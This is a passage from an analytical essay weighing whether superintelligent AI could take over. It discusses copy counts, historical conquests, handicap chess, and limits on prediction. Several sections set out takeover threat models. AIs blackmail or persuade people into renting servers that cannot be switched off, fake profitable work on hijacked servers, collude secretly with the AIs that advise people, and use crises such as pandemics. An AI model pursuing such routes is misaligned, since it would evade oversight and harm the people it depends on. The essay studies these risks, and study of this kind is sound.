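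10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing used to make one such AI could therefore run 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky points out that this is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, more than a hundred times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The AIs would only start with that number, because they could earn money to rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. Each would also work about four times the hours of a full-time employee, since it would not sleep.

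The accuracy of the answer depends on the two inputs. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million copies. Karnofsky also assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, and an earlier arrival would mean fewer computers to run it on. A commenter on *The Adolescence of Technology* estimated that AIs arriving soon would number in the millions, or tens of millions at most.

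In 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, summed up the AI he expected as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the definition. Each genius would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could do anything a person can do from a computer and could work alone for weeks. There would be millions of them, running at 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world might hold them back.

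Amodei then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country appears with 50 million such people, who think ten times as fast as we do. He thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. His company is trying to build this technology, which gives him inside knowledge and also an incentive to believe it will be very capable.

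Multiplying copies by speed puts the estimates on one scale:

| Estimate | Copies | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 300 million | the same | 300 million |
| Amodei, 2024 definition | millions | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 100 million per million copies |
| Amodei, 2026 thought experiment | 50 million | 10 times | 500 million |

The last column is a generous estimate because it assumes that the AIs can always divide up the work, but nine copies could not, for example, finish a nine-day experiment in one day.

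Even so, all these figures are on the scale of a large country's workforce, which affects which humans we should compare an AI with. The clever people in the Swedish and Nordic studies had to get others to hire them, promote them or vote for them before they could direct anyone. Someone with an IQ of 160 and no staff has only his own working hours. A population of copies already has a staff, which needs no recruiting, training or wages. If the copies work well together, which is far from certain, the closest human equivalent is a very large organisation. Genewein and colleagues also use a large group as their comparison, setting the threshold for superintelligence at tens of thousands of experts. They add that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies.

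This considerably weakens the objection from clever people but doesn't remove it. A large organisation's power also comes from what it owns and whom it can command, and Amodei's imaginary country would start with only its staff.

### What the copies would depend on

A person who leaves a job can still think, but an AI stops when its computer does, so every copy depends on a data centre, electricity and whoever owns them. An AI also has no legal standing, so it cannot own a building or go to court to keep one. The company that owns the computers can delete the copies without asking anybody.

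Karnofsky doubts that unplugging servers would hold the AIs back for long. But because most of the servers would be in a few places, he thinks the AIs would first need a headquarters that people could not switch off. They might blackmail someone into renting property for them, or persuade someone with an honest promise of better treatment once the AIs were in charge. The site would belong to a human on paper, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. Or the AIs might take over a company's own servers and fake the signs of profitable work.

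All these routes need either people who can be won over or computers with security holes, so the strength of Karnofsky's argument depends on persuasion and hacking, not just the number of copies. Running only a few AIs would not necessarily help. Karnofsky borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's image of dry tinder waiting for sparks. If there are many computers for rent and hardly any AIs using them, one escaped AI with a few human helpers could multiply quickly and meet little competition.

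Amodei thinks the lack of a body is less of an obstacle, because an AI could take over existing robots and self-driving cars or design new ones. He also notes that people already do a great deal for people they have never met. But most of them do it because someone pays them or has authority over them, and an AI would still have to get the money or authority.

Copies also share their faults. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a future with one to five AI companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies, so that roughly ten minds would make almost every decision. He worried about whose values those minds would have. Copying also means that a trick that fools one copy will probably fool the other 999,999, and that every copy will have any mistake made in training, whereas an army of a million people includes some who will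 notice a bad order and a few who will refuse it.

The cost of being alike is easy to calculate. Suppose that N copies each estimate the same quantity, that each estimate has variance σ², and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N]

If the copies' errors are independent, averaging the answers of a million copies reduces the variance to a millionth. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, a million copies, or even a billion, only halve it. A million copies of one AI are thus a poor substitute for a million different advisers. They are much more useful when someone can check the answers. If a million copies each try a different route to a proof, only one has to succeed, and it doesn't matter if the rest all fail for the same reason.

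Owners have good reasons to run as many copies as they can afford. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. If all the trends of the past decade continued for another ten years, including the growth in spending on computers, then for every AI running today there could be more copies than there are people in the world. They warn that the trends may not last and that better AIs may need more computing each. Still, even if the copies depend on people for electricity and computers, people may have plenty of reasons to supply them.

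### People who have AI too

All the comparisons so far have been between AI and people working without it. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is a mistake, and deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people who use it. They argue that human intelligence is special because we can use tools and absorb other intelligences into our own. For example, a person with a calculator can do what the calculator does and also knows which sums are worth doing.

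They admit an exception for tasks where speed matters most. In chess, a human paired with an AI can hardly do better than play whatever the AI recommends. They think few tasks outside games are like this. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. When a job does need superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge overall.

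Genewein and colleagues reply that comparing AI with people who use it leaves no fixed human standard, because people become more capable whenever their tools improve. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. Nothing could then count as superintelligence, however far it surpassed everyone alive. This is why their tens of thousands of experts have only the technology of 2010, with which they could not build a superintelligence in the ten years they are given.

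Genewein and colleagues also considered counting an AI as superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to how well it performs. This test addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point more directly, since it measures what the people contribute. They decided against it partly because it could set the bar much higher. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken idea that people were no longer needed. Even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, someone would still have to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

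Choosing a definition doesn't settle who would be in control. A team of people and an AI should do at least as well as the AI alone if the people know when to defer to it and can keep up. But they may overrule good advice, which makes the team worse, or check every step, which slows it to human speed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that checking every step is a problem. They write that if a person has to approve every action, usually either the approval becomes a formality or the firm loses out to a less careful rival, so they prefer monitoring.

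Their argument also assumes that the AI is helping. Karnofsky's scenario is most dangerous when the AIs that people turn to for help are secretly working with the others, in which case having an AI of one's own is no protection. A chess player who copies an engine's moves will win many games without understanding the moves. If the engine picked moves meant to lose an important game, the player would probably not notice until the position was hopeless.

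## What apes, conquests and handicap chess show

No superintelligence exists yet, so people on all sides of the debate argue from cases in which one party was much cleverer, better equipped or more skilful than another. Common examples are human dominance over other apes, the conquests by small European forces in the sixteenth century, and chess games in which a strong engine starts without some of its pieces.

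### Humans and other apes

People dominate the planet even though other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom attributes this to our cleverer brains. The fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and he thinks the fate of people would likewise come to depend on a superintelligence. Yudkowsky made the same comparison using chimpanzees in reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, according to the online essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

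The comparison with apes works only if humans dominate other apes because of their intelligence, and if a superintelligence would differ from us as we differ from other apes. The essay objects that the comparison rests on a sample of one. Other pairs of species fit the pattern less well. Crows, for example, are much cleverer than pigeons but have no control over what happens to pigeons.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that individual intelligence explains human dominance. In a lecture, *The Secret of Our Success* (Henrich, 2016), he described Europeans who got lost in places where other people had lived for thousands of years. The explorers Burke and Wills, stranded at Cooper's Creek in Australia in 1861, could neither fish nor hunt there. They lived for a while on fish from local people and on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared correctly, but both men died. CIFAR, a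 Canadian research institute, recounts how Sir John Franklin and 128 officers and crew died after ice trapped them off King William Island, in a region where Inuit families raised children. The explorers had the same kind of brain as the locals and lacked only their know-how. Henrich concludes that humans owe their success to "collective brains", the ability of groups to learn from one another over generations.

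*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of how human and ape intelligence differ. If humans simply have more general intelligence, even small children should beat apes on every kind of task. If humans have a special talent for learning from others, children too young to have absorbed much culture should beat apes only on social tasks. The researchers gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On physical tasks, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or using a stick to reach one, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent right and the orangutans about 59 percent. On social tasks, such as solving a problem after watching someone else solve it, the children got about 74 percent right and the apes 33 to 36 percent.

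The tests were not quite fair to the apes, who had to read human gestures. But the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were still early in their development, so the equal scores on physical tasks don't show that an adult chimpanzee reasons about objects as well as an adult human.

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that human power grew through technology, not biology, also applies to the comparison between humans and apes. The writer David Chapman says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. He overstates this somewhat, since people had fire and spears and had settled most of the world's land before farming began.

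The usual reply is that learning a culture requires a sufficiently capable brain. Chimpanzees have watched each other for millions of years and have never built a canoe. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a general increase in the capacity to process information accounts for everything distinctive about human thought, including social learning. In one experiment they cite, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned by imitation to open a puzzle box in one or two stages, but only three- and four-year-old children learned a three-stage solution. If most useful skills take a few more steps than an ape can follow, apes will never start to accumulate them. On this account, intelligence did give humans their power, but through knowledge that took thousands of generations to accumulate.

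It is less clear whether another jump of that size lies ahead. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observes that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology or for passing on culture. A fairly simple change could therefore have made them much better at both. AI companies already select for such abilities, so they are less likely to have missed an equally simple improvement. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) argues that the gap between chimpanzees and modern humans is a step from zero to one, which can happen only once.

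An AI would not need to take that step again, because it would start with nearly everything that people have written down. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that fears of AI domination are mistaken, but he writes that today's language models can draw on immensely more knowledge than any person has. Henrich's theory also suggests that AIs could add to this knowledge quickly. According to Harvard Magazine (2023), one corollary of the theory is that larger and better-connected populations accumulate know-how faster, and Henrich cites studies of traditional tools on Pacific islands as evidence. Millions of AI copies that directly shared what they learned would be a very large and extremely well-connected population. The cultural account therefore gives a reason to fear superintelligence, although people usually bring it up to calm such fears. It also suggests a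 limit, since people built up much of their know-how by trying things out. For example, the first cook could not have learned from reading which way of preparing nardoo was safe.

The biggest difference between the two cases is that people design AI systems, run them on their own equipment and have a way to switch them off, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over the first humans. Bostrom himself says that people have the advantage of making the first move. Dominance is also much less than unlimited power, since people are far more intelligent than rats but have not eliminated them from most cities.

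### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Unlike humans and chimpanzees, the conquistadors and the people they conquered had the same kind of brain. The conquests are evidence of how much a small force can take when its advantages are only moderate. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses them to argue against the view that an AI would need godlike technology to take over the world.

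Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men (600 according to Macmillan's textbook *Spanish Conquest in the New World*) and set out to conquer an empire of several million people. Its capital, Tenochtitlán, fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush at a meeting, and gave orders through him for months. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, helped draw up a plan in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, although his attack on Aden that year failed.

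Kokotajlo argues that luck cannot explain three such conquests by men from the same small region within a few decades, and that there were few failures. Some expeditions did fail, including the one led by Pánfilo de Narváez, who had earlier commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés. He marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived.

Historians attribute the Spanish victories to a combination of causes, as Macmillan notes, and disagree most about the role of disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* credits the smallpox that swept through Tenochtitlán in 1521 as much as Spanish arms and strategy. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and an epidemic. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, that it struck his local allies too, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success.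 Even if an epidemic had killed nine people in ten, Pizarro's 168 men would still have faced hundreds of thousands, which partly supports Kokotajlo's view. But an army is much weaker than its size suggests when it has lost its commanders and its soldiers are nursing their families.

For an AI, the equivalent of smallpox would be any crisis that weakens people but leaves computers running. A pandemic is the obvious example, and an AI able to cause one would not have to wait for it to happen by chance. But people run the power stations, so a crisis bad enough to severely weaken human resistance could also cut off the AI's electricity.

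Local people did most of the fighting in Mexico. For the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Many of these allies resented Aztec rule, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. The conquest is less astonishing than the figure of 500 men against several million suggests, because Cortés mostly redirected power that already existed. Kokotajlo imagines a similar scenario with AI, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up as the real rulers.

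The comparison is weakest for weapons. The Spanish had steel armour, horses and gunpowder, all new to the Aztecs and Incas. The Portuguese had better ships than their enemies, though some of those enemies had more cannon. Kokotajlo suggests that better software for drones and missile defences, along with hacking and propaganda, might give an AI a comparable lead. But Cortés's men brought their own weapons, whereas an AI would have to get its drones from the people it was fighting. It would also be running on computers those people controlled.

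Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment could have conquered Mexico. He infers that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, thanks to practice. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The inference depends on a guess about something that never happened, and Kokotajlo says he is not a historian. Still, it would explain why two emperors let armed strangers come close enough to kidnap them.

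An AI would have no practice at taking over the world, though it would have read about past attempts. Defenders can learn too. When American warships came to force Japan open to trade in 1853, the Dutch had already warned the Japanese government. Japan's rulers kept well away from the visitors, and the country stayed independent. People have been discussing AI takeover for decades, which is far more warning than Atahualpa had. But they also give AI systems much closer access than he gave Pizarro, including to their offices, their private messages and the software that runs their companies.

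The Spanish were no more intelligent than the Aztecs, so the conquests cannot show that more intelligence brings more power. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's intelligence might make up for its lack of experience, which is plausible, but his cases do not test this. They are better evidence that an AI might not need to be superintelligent to be dangerous, because they suggest that a large society can fall to a small force with modest advantages.

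### Chess with missing pieces

Chess makes it possible to measure skill and resources separately. Players have ratings on the Elo scale, where a strong club player has about 2,000 points and the best humans have a little over 2,800. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. If A is 400 points ahead, the power of ten is 10^(−1), so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Estimates put the best engines at around 3,500. Against a master rated 2,400, such an engine would have an expected score of 0.998, which amounts to giving up one draw in about 280 games.

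A handicap removes some of the stronger player's pieces before the first move. Volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free chess engine, to play people with a handicap. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an unusually careful test, with prize money to make the players try hard and measures to prevent cheating. In 31 of the games, Leela started without a rook. Each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the speed of a blitz game, in which each side has a few minutes. Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5, for a score of 22 out of 31.

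Turning the Elo formula round converts that score into a rating difference:

400 × log₁₀(22/9) ≈ 155

Leela beat a field of serious tournament players with an average rating of 2166, and played like someone rated 2321. If it would have played at about 3500 with all its pieces, playing without a rook lowered its rating by nearly 1200 points. Leela did better against the stronger players, partly because it let the weaker ones have early draws. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that an even match would need an opponent rated about 2400 if Leela is missing a rook, and about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, if it is missing only a knight.

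Leela did much better when the humans had less time to think. In blitz games at rook odds, against grandmasters from the world's top 50 with an average rating of 2714, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. That corresponds to a rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games at the same odds. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, expected the change from knight odds to rook odds to help him more than it did.

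Strong human players can beat Leela when its handicap is bigger or the games are slower. Leela played the former US champion Joel Benjamin without one of its knights, with an hour for each game. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes a score of 4–3 in Benjamin's favour before the last game. In a challenge described in *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026), the engine gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. A $300 prize went to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2,700, won it.

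| Leela starts without | Pace | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
| A knight | Slow | Benjamin | Benjamin led 4–3 with one game left |
| A rook | Blitz | Top-50 grandmasters | Leela scored 75 percent |
| A rook | Blitz | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Slow | Jerusalem field, average 2166 | Leela scored 71 percent |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | Blitz | Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |
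| A queen | Bullet (about a minute each) | Nakamura | Drawn match |

Weaker players had little chance even against an early version of Leela. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports that in early 2024, Leela played without one of its knights and scored 92 percent over 1,123 games at various speeds, against opponents with an average rating of 2389. The rating formula predicts about the same score for a player who is rated 400 points above the opponents and has no handicap.

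Leela improved a great deal once its developers prepared it for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat it at knight odds, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, faced a new network trained for such games and won one, lost six and drew seven. Knowing how an opponent tends to go wrong helps in overcoming a handicap, but an ordinary engine assumes perfect replies. When it is a knight down, it therefore rates nearly every move as losing and has little basis for choosing one that people find hard to answer.

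In the Jerusalem games, Leela kept the position complicated until the human overlooked something, and then won as the human made further small errors. No human won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another engine, and some lost with 90 to 92 percent. The humans who won simplified the game into an endgame in which the extra rook decided the result. This suggests that people who have more resources than a cleverer opponent should keep the contest slow and simple where they can.

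But skill cannot replace resources altogether. A player left with only a king cannot win, however well he plays, because a king alone cannot give checkmate.

Chess also leaves out a lot that matters in a real conflict, and some of the omissions favor the engine. The whole board is visible, so Leela never has to guess where the opponent's pieces are. The rules stay the same, and the opponent cannot refuse to play, get help or unplug the machine. Any of Leela's opponents could have won easily by copying another engine's moves, but the rules forbid it. Leela and its sister programs had also played more than a million handicap games by December 2025, whereas an AI that tried to seize a country and failed might not get another attempt. Leela's operators chose its openings partly by how well they had worked against people.

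Other omissions make chess harder for the engine than the world might be for an AI. A chess player can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, whereas an AI could earn money and spend it on more computers. People can also change sides, unlike chess pieces, and Cortés won with an army that had mostly joined him after he landed. Leela's opponents knew from the first move that they were in a contest, but an AI that seemed helpful could improve its position for years before anyone realised it was competing with them.

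### What the three cases support together

The three cases make premise 3 more believable because they suggest that an AI could start with modest means and acquire the rest of what it needs. Leela wins after starting without a rook, Cortés turned a few hundred men into an army, and humans began with stone tools and built everything they have now. Starting with much less than its opponents is therefore not enough reason to dismiss an AI.

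None of the winners began with nothing, though, and how much they could achieve depended heavily on their opponents. Leela's advantage shrinks by hundreds of points when people have time to think, and the Spanish needed enemies who were divided and did not know what to expect. Chess is the only one of these cases that isolates skill, and it shows that skill can make up for a large disadvantage but not for every disadvantage. Nobody can work out from a chess rating whether a real AI's position would be like missing a knight or like having only a king, because that depends on what it could reach from its computer and what people would give it.

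## The limits of prediction and computation

A chess engine has complete information about the board and can calculate exactly what position each of its moves will produce, but an AI acting in the world would have neither advantage. This matters for premise 2, that better reasoning finds plans that work for almost any aim, because every plan includes a prediction of its results. Some events are impossible to predict however good the reasoning, and some problems could take any computer millions of years to solve. These limits count against premise 2 only if a useful plan would require such a prediction or solution.

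### Chaos, pinball and the weather

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. An initial error e then grows to e × 2^(t/2) after t days. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size E, it lasts for

t = 2 × log₂(E/e) days

If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a million times more accurately extends the forecast by about 40 days, because a million is about 2²⁰ and each of the 20 doublings takes two days. Another 40 days would require another million-fold improvement. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as a logarithmic return on better measurement and argues that it limits any intelligence, however great.

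In pinball, a steel ball rolls down a sloping table and bounces off round disks. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce.

Simple geometry shows where such a factor can come from. Suppose the ball hits a disk of radius R nearly head-on, but a small distance δ to one side of where the player expected. The disk's surface slopes differently there, by an angle of δ/R, and this turns the ball's path by twice as much. After the ball has travelled a further distance L, its position is off by

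δ × (1 + 2L/R)

If a ball bouncing between round disks travels twice a disk's radius between bounces, each bounce multiplies any error in its predicted position by five. Twelve bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million. An atom is roughly a ten-billionth of a metre across, so an error that size grows to about 2.4 centimetres, as large as the disks themselves. A player who knows the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Knowing it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, raises that only to about twelve.

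Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from doing much better than that. Measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain, so the ball still becomes unpredictable after a similar number of bounces.

Real weather may be even harder to predict than the doubling example suggests. Physics Today's *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* contrasts two accounts by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In his 1963 model, forecasts can reach as far ahead as we like if the initial error is small enough. In his 1969 account, forecasts probably have a fixed limit, even as the initial error shrinks towards zero, because small features of the atmosphere change faster than large ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an error takes eight days to spread from storms to whole weather systems, four days to grow to the size of a storm, two days for the step before that,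 and so on. The total, 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + …, never exceeds sixteen days, so the error reaches whole weather systems within that time however small it was at the start.

Hakim (2025) cites simulations that support a limit of this kind. In them, cutting the initial error by up to 90 percent extended useful forecasts to about 17 days, five days beyond the current range of a leading forecasting system. At the recent rate of progress, forecasters would reach that limit in 40 to 50 years.

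Voosen (2025) reports in *30-day forecasts?* that AI weather models suggest the traditional two-week limit on forecasting may not be definite. In one experiment, researchers searched for the starting conditions from which an AI model would have best forecast past weather. Forecasts from those conditions stayed useful for more than 30 days. But the search can't be done in advance because it requires knowing the weather that followed, and some of the adjustments to the starting conditions may have cancelled out the model's mistakes instead of describing the atmosphere better.

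AI models may also be unreliable on this point. Selz and Craig's *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* tested an AI model by giving it very small initial errors. In conventional models, which calculate the physics directly, such errors grow very fast at first, mainly where clouds form and release heat. The AI model did not reproduce this early growth at all, so its results would imply that weather is predictable without limit. Either the conventional models exaggerate the early growth or the AI model never learned it, perhaps because it trained on data too coarse to show it. The second explanation seems more likely, because the growth also follows from theory. Even if weather can be predicted thirty days ahead, that is only about twice the old limit.

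A chaotic system can still have predictable statistics. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Madrid on a given day next July, but anyone can look up how often it usually does. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might be better than people at predicting such statistics and might find patterns that people have missed. They add that in some chaotic systems the statistics also change unpredictably, so even this kind of forecast fails.

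### Physics, logic and hard problems

Genewein and colleagues list other limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Nothing travels faster than light, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes at least a fifteenth of a second. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. There are also physical limits on how fast matter can compute and how much information a finite space can hold. Some arrangements of matter are impossible to build with finite energy, and experiments on things too complex to simulate have to run in real time. Every measurement has finite precision, so even a superintelligence would never know the exact state of the world.

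Most of these limits are far from being reached. At room temperature, Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy for erasing a bit at about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a data centre using 100 megawatts could erase up to about 3 × 10²⁸ bits a second. Karnofsky assumed that one AI able to do a remote worker's job would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. Even if each operation erased a thousand bits, Landauer's limit would allow the data centre to run about 300 billion such AIs. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum, but the limit would not keep an AI near the human level.

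Logic also limits what an AI can compute. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. An AI could work around this in practice by writing its own software in a form that is easy to check. The theorem also rules out a perfect general test for whether a program will ever do something harmful, which is a problem for people who want to keep AI safe.

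A computer could solve some problems in principle but not in any reasonable time. Suppose a delivery van must leave a depot, visit four towns and come back by the shortest route. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Half of them are the other half driven backwards, which leaves 12 routes to compare. With 19 towns there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need nearly two years. With 24 towns it would need almost ten million years.

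Some methods find the shortest route without trying every one, but nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, meaning that the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether such a method exists is known as the P versus NP question. It was still open in early December 2026, though most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.

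AI may show that some of these problems are easier than people thought. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026. This is roughly the conjecture that the time needed to solve one central problem of this family grows exponentially in the worst case. A refutation would not settle P versus NP, because the time could grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

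However, the problems people need to solve are often easier than the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no shorter one exists. Real points tend to form clusters and rows, so a good program can rule out enormous numbers of routes at once. A driver can also usually manage with a route that is 1 percent too long, which is much easier to find. Genewein and colleagues say that approximate solutions often need far less computing than the worst-case limits suggest. Those limits matter most when someone chooses a hard problem on purpose, as the designer of a cipher does.

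The listed limits are therefore little help in predicting which plans would fail, as Genewein and colleagues concede. Anyone arguing that a particular plan is impossible has to show that it needs an exact answer to a hard problem, and most plans can work with a good enough answer.

### How much a reasoner can infer from little data

An AI might learn much more from limited information than people would. Yudkowsky argues this in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, in which people have bred themselves to be much cleverer than today's humans. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that encodes pictures from another world, which arrive years apart. Whole generations of scientists study each picture, and from very few of them they work out a good deal about the senders and the physics of their universe. The senders turn out to be running the human world as a simulation, and they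 think so slowly that people have enough time to learn about them, gain their trust and escape.

The people represent the AI, and the senders represent its makers. Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would consider general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He does not claim that it would already prefer general relativity to Newton's theory of gravity.

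That qualification is important because three frames could not show whether Newtonian gravity or general relativity is right. The two theories' predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface. Over a fall of one metre, that comes to about a nanometre, while one pixel of a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. If the AI favoured general relativity, it would be because the theory seemed more elegant, not because of the pictures. An AI could think of the right theory much sooner than people did and still need better instruments to confirm it.

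The prediction method used by AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, makes fewer mistakes on average than any other, but it still makes some. Even an ideal reasoner needs data to tell one possible world from another, and k bits of data can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities.

Much of what a planner needs to know is accidental. An AI cannot use physics to work out a password that someone picked at random, which of two guards is on duty tonight, or what a minister decided in an unrecorded meeting. The laws of nature are simple and affect everything, so a clever observer can find traces of them almost anywhere. A random password leaves no such traces, so an AI has to get it from someone or somewhere.

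The story understates how much information an AI would start with. The people in it begin with a few pictures, whereas today's AI systems begin with much of what humanity has written. An AI acting in the world would mostly lack current, local facts, and it could collect many of those by searching the internet or asking people. How much it could learn would depend on its access to these sources as well as its reasoning.

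### Forecasting as a live test

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that trained people, especially in teams, would keep up with AI at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think that chance decides much of the outcome of such events (a high "irreducible error") and that good forecasters are already close to the best accuracy possible. Recent forecasting results test this prediction.

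The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, shows what irreducible error means. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose that, on all the information available, an event has a probability q, and the forecaster says p. The expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The second term is the forecaster's error, which is zero if p = q. The first term is the same for every forecaster. If q is 0.7, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21, and a good human forecaster who says 0.6 expects 0.22. A superintelligence could improve on the human's expected score by only 0.01, unless it found information that the human did not have.

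The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' 2025 lead at 0.017 Brier points, or about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI would draw level in November 2026. In July 2026, four months before that date, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets.

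The comparison has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust statistically for differences between the questions people and AI answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are easy to approach with a sports database and nothing like the unusual situations decision-makers ask about. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

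Its other objection is that AI systems may copy the market prices they receive with the questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked this for the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None beat the market price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not clearly beat it either, so the finding doesn't show that the superforecasters were doing something the AI systems could not.

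The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which people and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the one in early 2026 worked. Ten professional forecasters had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions, and compared them with the professionals' combined forecasts on 99 questions. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the bots' score is

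100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of 0 means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column converts each score into the typical shortfall in the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the most recent season.

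| Season | Bots' average score | 95 percent confidence interval | Bots' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 11 percent |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | 9 percent |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 16 percent |
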